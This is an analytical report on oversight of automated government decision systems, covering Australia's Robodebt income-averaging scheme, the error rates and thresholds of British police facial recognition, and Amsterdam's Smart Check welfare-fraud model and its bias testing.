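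Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging as proof of a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114 (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The Royal Commission found that the 114 had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. A University of Sydney article (2023) gives a lower count of 220 rulings that invalidated debts, perhaps because not every decision that questioned averaging also invalidated the debt.

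Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. The department followed the tribunal's directions in that case, such as seeking other evidence of income, and went on averaging everyone else's income.

The tribunal held these first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal by the department would have moved a case to the second level, which usually publishes its decisions, but the department never appealed. Its lawyers mostly saw no legal error to appeal against, and in May 2018 one of them also warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) pointed out while the scheme was still running that the government had never used its right to appeal. The department also did not tell tribunal members about earlier rulings, so each member had to work out the problem again.

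The decisions did not reach the top of the departments either. By law, the secretary of the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Kyrou notes that the Royal Commission found nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read a key 2017 ruling and told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per employee per year. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have searched the decisions for the word "averaging".

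Correcting one case therefore repairs a system only if someone with the power to change the rule and a duty to act learns of the pattern. Here the duty formally existed, but the officials who knew of the decisions could leave the rule unchanged without having to explain why to anyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved the first compensation settlement, who wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the decisions or appealing them to a court.

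### What appeals can and can't measure

Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 robodebts reached the tribunal. (He counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, more than the court's figure.) Many people never received the letter, and those who did found no explanation of the sum. People also had to go through an internal review before they could appeal. Officials could therefore misread the low appeal rate as a sign that almost everyone accepted their debt.

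The outcomes of appeals are equally hard to interpret. If people with wrong debts are $k$ times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones, then

$$\text{odds that an appealed debt is wrong} = k \times \text{odds that any debt is wrong}.$$

For illustration, treat the tribunal's 431 adverse decisions as wrong debts and the 114 others as correct ones. (This is crude, since some people who won may still have owed something.) The odds among appeals are then about 3.8 to 1. The share of all debts that were wrong depends on $k$:

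| How likely people with wrong debts were to appeal, compared with others | Share of all debts that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 88% |
| Equally likely | 79% |
| Ten times as likely | 27% |

Appeals alone can't show which row is right. The department could have checked by selecting debts at random and asking employers for the fortnightly wages, as its officers used to do. Even if only 27% of debts were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one wrong debt more than 99.99% of the time.

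Appeals also arrive late. A tribunal source quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database said the delay for robodebts was at least six to eight months. At 20,000 notices a week, 520,000 notices would go out in six months.

Small errors may never lead to an appeal, because few people would challenge a difference of a few dollars even if they noticed it. Carney describes a separate mistake in which Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, misallocated earnings when a pay period spanned two benefit fortnights. The resulting overpayments and underpayments were usually small, and the mistake went undetected from 2004 to 2020.

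For Robodebt, though, the biased sample should not have mattered much. Comparing error rates takes many cases, but one well-argued decision was enough to show the fault in Robodebt, because a rule that is unlawful for one person for a general reason is unlawful for everyone in the same position. Carney's ruling of March 2017 showed the fault more than two and a half years before the scheme ended.

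### What finally stopped it

Others examined the rule directly, starting before the first debt notice. The Royal Commission's report traces what they concluded and what happened next.

| Date | Who examined averaging | Conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | It might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
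| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | The system's rules matched the law | Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | The law did not permit it | Social Services never had the draft advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers in the *Masterton* court case | It could not establish the debt | Human Services recalculated the debt as nil |
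| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | It could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income | The government gave up averaging as sole proof in November |

In *Masterton*, the department corrected an output to keep the rule. If it had defended the debt, a Federal Court judge would have ruled publicly on averaging. The department reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the case by leaving the applicant nothing to dispute. An agency that gives in to everyone who complains forcefully enough can look responsive while it continues to charge everyone else.

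The case nevertheless led government lawyers to suggest seeking the Solicitor-General's advice, which left the department few options in the next case, *Amato*. The government settled *Amato* in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement was formalised, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Recipients began a class action the same day. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel what remained unpaid.

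In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was lawful. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The court approved the new settlement in June 2026. Recipients can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or apply for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill because someone close to them died in connection with the debts.

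About 125,000 people stand to benefit from the compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*), and the court estimates that the last individual payments will arrive in July 2028. Carney puts the total cost of the cancelled and refunded debts and the settlement at A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the wider package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the largest part.

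### The lawyers and the Ombudsman

Robodebt is a difficult case for advocates of design oversight because plenty of it took place and failed to stop the scheme. Lawyers examined the rule before launch, and the Ombudsman investigated it. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), one official objected in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing.

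The lawyers' first review compared the proposed rule with the wording of the law and found the mismatch before the software had harmed anyone. But the proposal could go to Cabinet without their advice attached. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal. Later legal work was worse. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case. As Neilson (2023) recounts in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the Royal Commission called the two departments' legal teams "compromised".

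The Ombudsman also obtained the 2014 advice after pressing for it, but officials falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. It cleared the other four people it investigated and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's report. He wrote that he was satisfied the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. By that standard, the warehouse worker's debt of A$5,850 was accurate, since the only available information was a yearly total. The useful test was whether the debts matched people's real fortnightly pay, which required payslips from outside the system. He also chose not to raise whether averaging had a legal basis, although the explanation he received made little sense. His report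 gave the kind of false reassurance that Green warns about in human review.

The objection therefore holds for design oversight that relies on the agency's own account and can only advise. It doesn't show that the fault was hard to find or that appeals would have worked better. The departments controlled which advice went to Cabinet, which drafts became final and which rulings were appealed. They could ignore anyone overseeing the scheme, whether that person reviewed its rule or individual debts, until a court case threatened to produce a public ruling.

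### Reforms since the inquiry

A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and a senior panel can issue guidance decisions that other members must consider in similar cases. These reforms help bring patterns in individual appeals to the attention of people who can act on them. Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017.

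Carney agrees that they stop an agency from hiding adverse rulings, but objects that the tribunal still learns of a fault only if enough people appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would not have to wait for complaints. Carney reports that the government's consultation paper on automation left out regulatory oversight and enforcement.

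Another automated welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has also operated unlawfully. It suspends payments to jobseekers who miss their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that Parliament had changed a mandatory penalty into one that required a decision about the person's circumstances, but nobody had programmed the change. An estimated 310,000 people also risked losing their payments because the software started a 28-day deadline too early. According to Carney, many of the framework's suspensions and demerit points don't count as final decisions, so people can't appeal them to the tribunal.

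## British police facial recognition: error rates that no single match reveals

A police officer who compares two photographs can often tell that face-matching software has picked the wrong person, but not whether it does so more often with Black women than with white men. By contrast, a tribunal member could find the fault in Robodebt by reading one file. The question of unequal error rates has arisen in Britain over two systems. South Wales Police used one to scan crowds through live cameras, which led to a Court of Appeal ruling in 2020. UK forces use the other to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database, and tests published in 2025 showed that it could make far more mistakes with some groups than with others.

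### From a face to a list of candidates

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how live matching works:

1. Police compile a watchlist, mostly from photographs taken in custody, and the software converts each face into numbers that describe its features.
2. A camera films passers-by, and the software finds each face and converts it in the same way.
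3. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and gives every pair a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software raises an alert. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to involve colleagues nearby, who may stop the person.

In a retrospective search, police start from an image they already have, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software lists the custody photographs that look most like it. Police can limit the length of the list and set a similarity threshold that a photograph must reach to appear. Without a threshold, the search returns its closest matches even if the person police are looking for has never been arrested.

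Suppose a camera films a thief who isn't in the database, and the closest photograph, of an innocent person, gets a similarity score of 0.84. The officer receives that photograph if the threshold is 0.8 and nothing if it is 0.9. However, a threshold of 0.9 would also exclude a correct match if blurred footage lowered its score to 0.87. Manufacturers generally suggest a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. The choice affects every later search, so checking it is design oversight.

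### Why the "human failsafe" was not enough

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras. He said they had filmed him in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

On the day in the shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong. Officers did not intervene after one of the wrong matches, which implies that they did after the other. Two cases are too few to show much about how well officers check matches in general.

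A lower court dismissed Bridges's claim in 2019, partly because of this "human failsafe". Before the force could stop anyone, two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on the match. The court thought the failsafe helped the force meet the public sector equality duty. This duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, even when a policy looks neutral.

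The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. At paragraph 185 it held that the failsafe did not discharge the duty, which concerns the process a public body follows before and while it adopts a policy. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that juries in criminal trials hear warnings about this. They also pointed out that the failsafe didn't address Bridges's main complaint, that the force had never obtained information about possible bias in its software.

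The lower court had seen no evidence that the software was biased, and the appeal court did not find that it was. But the appeal judges wrote that relying on this lack of evidence "was to put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence. A witness from the supplier said that the training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to it.

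South Wales Police argued that it was still running a trial and was keeping its equality assessment under review. The court replied that a trial, if anything, makes it more important to gather the information early. It also ruled against the force on privacy law and on its data protection assessment.

### 290 alerts and no record of the crowd

The force did have some statistics from Police Constable Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed the alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018. Of the 290 alerts, 82 were true and 208 were false. He classed the people in 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the true ones as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

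To calculate a false positive rate, however, the force also needed to know how many people in each group had walked past without triggering an alert. It had no record of this because the software immediately deleted their facial data to protect their privacy. The Court of Appeal therefore held that Edgell's figures did not answer the challenge.

An example with 100,000 passers-by shows how much the missing number matters. Going by the percentages, 205 of the false alerts were for white north Europeans and 3 were for everyone else.

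| Everyone else's share of the crowd | False positive rate for everyone else | False positive rate for white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 of 500, or 0.6% | 205 of 99,500, or 0.21% |
| 1.44% | 3 of 1,440, or 0.21% | 205 of 98,560, or 0.21% |
| 5% | 3 of 5,000, or 0.06% | 205 of 95,000, or 0.22% |

If people other than white north Europeans made up 0.5% of the crowd, the software wrongly flagged them at almost three times the rate of white north Europeans, but if they made up 5%, it was about a quarter of the rate. The 208 false alerts are therefore consistent with bias against either group, or with no bias. A larger crowd would lower all the rates but not change the ratios between them.

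A head count might not have settled the matter either, because three false alerts are too few to give a precise rate. A count of three is plausible if the true average is anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 false alerts. In a group of 500 people, that means a false positive rate between 0.12% and 1.75%, which includes the 0.21% rate for white people. Small fairness audits are unreliable for the same reason, since they also have too few cases.

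Edgell's figures for men and women are also misleading. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, but these percentages depend partly on how many wanted men and women happened to walk past. If half of the 100,000 passers-by were women, the software wrongly flagged 84 of 50,000 women (0.17%) and 124 of 50,000 men (0.25%), so men were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Looking at the alerts together showed that a number of the false alerts for women involved two particular faces. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb", meaning someone with features so generic that the software matches them with many others. An officer dismissing one of these alerts would see an ordinary mistake, but someone who counted them could consider removing the two photographs from the watchlist or replacing them.

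The force could have kept more data about passers-by, but that would have reduced their privacy. It kept the camera footage for 31 days, so someone could in principle have sampled it to estimate the make-up of the crowd, though guessing people's ethnicity from video is unreliable. A test with volunteers avoids both problems because the testers know who everyone is.

Scientists at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, later ran such a test on software from the same maker, NEC, for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The forces' summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports that the live system has settings at which its accuracy does not differ significantly between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased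 and a statistically significant imbalance between groups appeared. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, the laboratory's test of another live system, found no significant differences at two of the three thresholds it considered. A force that asks only whether its software is biased may therefore get an answer that is true only at some thresholds.

None of this required the supplier's secret training data. Anil Jain, a computer scientist and expert witness for Bridges, had said that a thorough evaluation of that data was necessary to rule out bias. The data might help explain a bias, but testers can measure error rates without it by running the finished software on faces whose identities they already know.

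Live matching has since become much more accurate, at least in London. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, at a threshold of 0.6. Having only ten false alerts in a year makes a difference between groups even harder to find from police records.

### What the laboratory found in the national database search

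Unlike the system in *Bridges*, the Police National Database search does not use live cameras, and its software comes from a different company, Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software and published the results on 4 December 2025.

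The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The scientists used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and teenage police cadets. They built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. Then they ran two kinds of search:

- In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. The software should have found it.
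- In 3,914 searches, it contained no photograph of the volunteer. The correct answer was nobody, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

Unlike South Wales Police, the scientists therefore knew the correct answer for every search and how many searches there were in each group. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, its results depended heavily on where the scientists set it.

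| Person searched for | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At the lower setting, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Someone who compared only ethnic groups would have missed that almost all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76.

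The higher threshold eliminated false positives in the test, but the software now missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive can bring suspicion on someone who was once photographed in custody and resembles the person the police are looking for. The lookalike will often belong to the same group as that person.

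Error rates in real searches may be quite different from those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much security footage. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, and each additional photograph is another chance for a false match. At the same threshold, false positive rates are therefore probably higher in police use than in the test. The mix of people in the database also affects error rates, and the national database is unlikely to be as balanced as the test database.

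### Why checking each candidate leaves a gap

The Home Office's response to the results relied on an updated version of the human failsafe. A trained user and an investigating officer must each look at a possible match, and police must seek other evidence before they act on it. The Home Office said "policing is confident" these safeguards protect the public from the bias.

Officers' checks may well prevent many wrongful investigations. But the laboratory excluded them from its test, so the results don't show how many false candidates officers reject. Even good checks could leave the gap between groups intact.

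If officers rejected 90% of the false positives in every group, the rate would fall from 0.04% to 0.004% for white people and from 5.5% to 0.55% for Black people. The rate for Black people would still be more than 100 times as high. To bring it down to even the unchecked white rate, officers would have to reject over 99% of the false positives in searches for Black people. If officers are worse at telling apart faces from a group they know less well, checking could increase the ratio.

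The officers' task is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has searched millions of photographs for the one most like the suspect. A wrong candidate may therefore be a very close lookalike, and automation bias can make the officer even more likely to accept it.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police leaders knew about the system's bias for more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under.

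The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

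The complaint had some merit. In the laboratory, the software still found 91.9% of the people who were in the database at a threshold of 0.9, but it might find far fewer with blurred security footage. A lost lead can mean that police never identify someone who committed an assault. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the forces lost, because it counts right and wrong candidates alike. The forces could have rerun searches from old cases at both thresholds, choosing cases in which other evidence had established who the suspect was. That would have given the council an estimate of how many correct matches were lost because of the change.

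The software could also have been improved. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a version submitted for testing in 2024. An upgrade might have reduced the bias without the police losing as many leads.

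The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's operational setting found the right person in over 99% of the searches where it could have done so. At a threshold of 0.9 the figure was only 91.9%, so the operational setting must have been below 0.9, though not necessarily 0.8.

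The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was not told about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), its deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of it only the week before, which was disappointing because the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and police. By then, more than a year had passed since the chiefs received the finding. As with the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, people who might have pressed for a change did not have the information.

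Meanwhile, in spring 2025, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, urged them to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition. It wanted forces to run available images through the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

Essex Police acted differently when it identified possible accuracy and bias risks in its live system. It paused deployments before the regulator audited it, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes. Testing can uncover a fault, but someone must then decide how many leads or deployments to give up to fix it. The chiefs' council first accepted that loss, then decided a month later that it was too great.

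According to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a wrongful arrest enters the count only if a force recognises the mistake and reports it, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

### The replacement and the inspectors' report

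The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and as of December 2025 planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the volunteers' photographs, the software found everyone who was in the database and flagged nobody who wasn't, at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. Idemia's scores use a different scale.

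This is a large improvement, since police would no longer have to choose between false positives and missed matches, at least with clear photographs. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If each counts as one observation, finding no false positives among them shows with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate for Black women is below about 4.9%. Several photographs of the same person add some information, but much less than photographs of new people would.

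Differences between groups also reappear when the threshold is outside the best range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Poor footage could tempt police to lower the threshold below the best range, because correct matches from blurred images score lower.

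A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), which covers the new algorithm, says that test evidence will guide the recommended settings and that policing can consider changing them "as a matter of operational policy". Police leaders could therefore face the same choice as in 2024. On 4 November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). To influence such a choice, the watchdog would need to see the test results and have the power to reject a threshold.

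The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use retrospective searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectors' November 2026 report. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% that the higher threshold produced in 2024, which suggests that police had not returned to that threshold, although the two figures may cover different sets of searches.

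The inspectors found that in some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. The Home Office had cited those checks as the protection a year earlier. An audit by the data protection regulator had also found mixed compliance with data protection law among a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

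CaraComp reports that forces did not always record their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. If officers don't record which candidates they accepted and rejected, nobody can calculate how many wrong matches they caught, or whether they caught a smaller share for some groups than others.

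## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a full design review before launch

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a computer model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Before using it on real applications, the city measured how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups, which South Wales Police had not done with its cameras. The city tried Smart Check on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

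The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and describes the method in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city provided the model's code and documentation on request, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The results have some flaws, since the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data and some totals differ slightly from its published bias report.

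### How the model chose whom to investigate

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city's model, Smart Check, would take over the caseworker's first screening, flagging fewer people and finding more faulty applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

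The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that this type of model gives each input its own score and adds the scores up, so an official can see how much an applicant's assets, say, contributed to the total. How the model arrives at each input's score is much harder to follow. The model flagged anyone with a total above 0.56.

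The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". That label is a proxy target because it records what city staff concluded, and the city admitted that staff had interpreted the term subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, whose lab at the University of Amsterdam the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old decisions would inherit their biases.

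Smart Check also had output oversight. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the first employee worked through a checklist of six questions, including whether the three data points that most affected the score clearly pointed to a problem. Çapkurt thinks the process probably fell outside the GDPR's Article 22 because staff had this discretion. Applicants could also opt out of the scoring, but none did.

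The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project. Meuwese and colleagues found the work more careful than a similar project in Rotterdam, but could not establish why Amsterdam needed machine learning or why it had not considered simple written rules that anyone could read.

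### Four ways to count wrong flags

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model under four definitions.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
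| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth because flags against them were more often mistaken.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, since staff need to check only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants needed no investigation.

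But equalising the share of applicants wrongly flagged does not equalise the false positive rate. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the developers had brought the share wrongly flagged to exactly 15% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 15/53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or about 37%, for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have been more likely to face one than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

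When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise all four measures, so someone has to choose between them. In Amsterdam's case, the difference between the groups is uncertain because it depends on the judgement of the staff who labelled the cases.

### The first test and the correction

The developers ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

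The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. Unlike the model's errors, theirs fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data held 100 Western applicants, 45 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were. The developers would want to weight the cases so that each group counted as having 52.5 applicants worth investigating.

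1. Each worthy Western case counts as 52.5/45, or 1.17 cases, and each of the other Western cases as 47.5/55, or 0.86.
2. Each worthy non-Western case counts as 52.5/60, or 0.88 cases, and each of the others as 47.5/40, or 1.19.
3. The developers train the model again. Inputs that had helped it only because they were more common among non-Western applicants now lose much of their weight.

After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the old data about equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong became much larger, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The city did not see the effect on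 parents because it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023 the model scored 1,582 new applications and flagged 408, or 26%. The biases had changed direction.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
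| Reweighted model, past data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Sources disagree about how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, and that the applications it flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged under the old process. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, also writes that it selected cases more effectively than staff did.

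The two accounts could be based on different measures. If caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and a model flags 250, 125 of them wrongly, the share of wrong flags falls from 55% to 50%, but 70 more people face a needless investigation. The number of people wrongly flagged matters more under the city's definition of fairness, which concerned the burden on applicants.

Under either account of the pilot, there is no clean comparison between the model and the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare their results. The checklist procedure fits the second account, because the employees who used it saw a case after the model had flagged it. The city could have made a proper comparison by having caseworkers screen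 a random half of the applications without seeing the model's scores.

### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The training data came from people whom a caseworker had already found suspicious, and more than half of their cases were investigation-worthy. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A score means something different when the model moves from the first group to the second. If the score is a well-calibrated probability for the training data, and suspicious cases look the same in both groups, then

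$$\text{real odds} = \text{odds implied by the score} \times \frac{\text{odds among all applicants}}{\text{odds in the training data}}.$$

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27 to 1 that a case deserves investigation. But that assumes half of all cases do, as in the training data. Among all applicants the share was 7%, which lowers the odds to about 0.096 to 1, or a 9% chance. The threshold would have to be 0.93 for a case scoring exactly at it to have an even chance of deserving investigation. The real chance at 0.56 was probably higher than 9%, because the 7% counts only the people caseworkers flagged, and others may have deserved investigation too. Still, the calculation shows that a threshold that looks strict on old cases can flag far too many new ones. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

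The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. The selection of training cases may have caused it. If caseworkers had investigated Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion, the files would contain many Dutch people who had done nothing wrong. A model trained on those files would rate people in similar circumstances as low risk and flag others instead. This fits the first model's bias against non-Dutch applicants, which was the reverse of the caseworkers' bias.

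Reweighting then adjusted the model to the patterns in those files, which may not have held in 2023. For example, suppose many blameless migrants in the old data had several past addresses, so the retrained model relied less on addresses and more on irregular income. If the blameless applicants with irregular income in 2023 were mostly Dutch, the model would wrongly flag more Dutch people. The correction might also have gone too far. If a smaller share of Dutch applicants needed investigation, a model that flagged both groups at the same rate would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often.

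Chance could account for some of the reversal too. If half the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference means about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. With no real difference between the sexes, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in eight. Detecting such a gap reliably, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, would take around 2,600 applicants of each sex, more than three times the number in the pilot.

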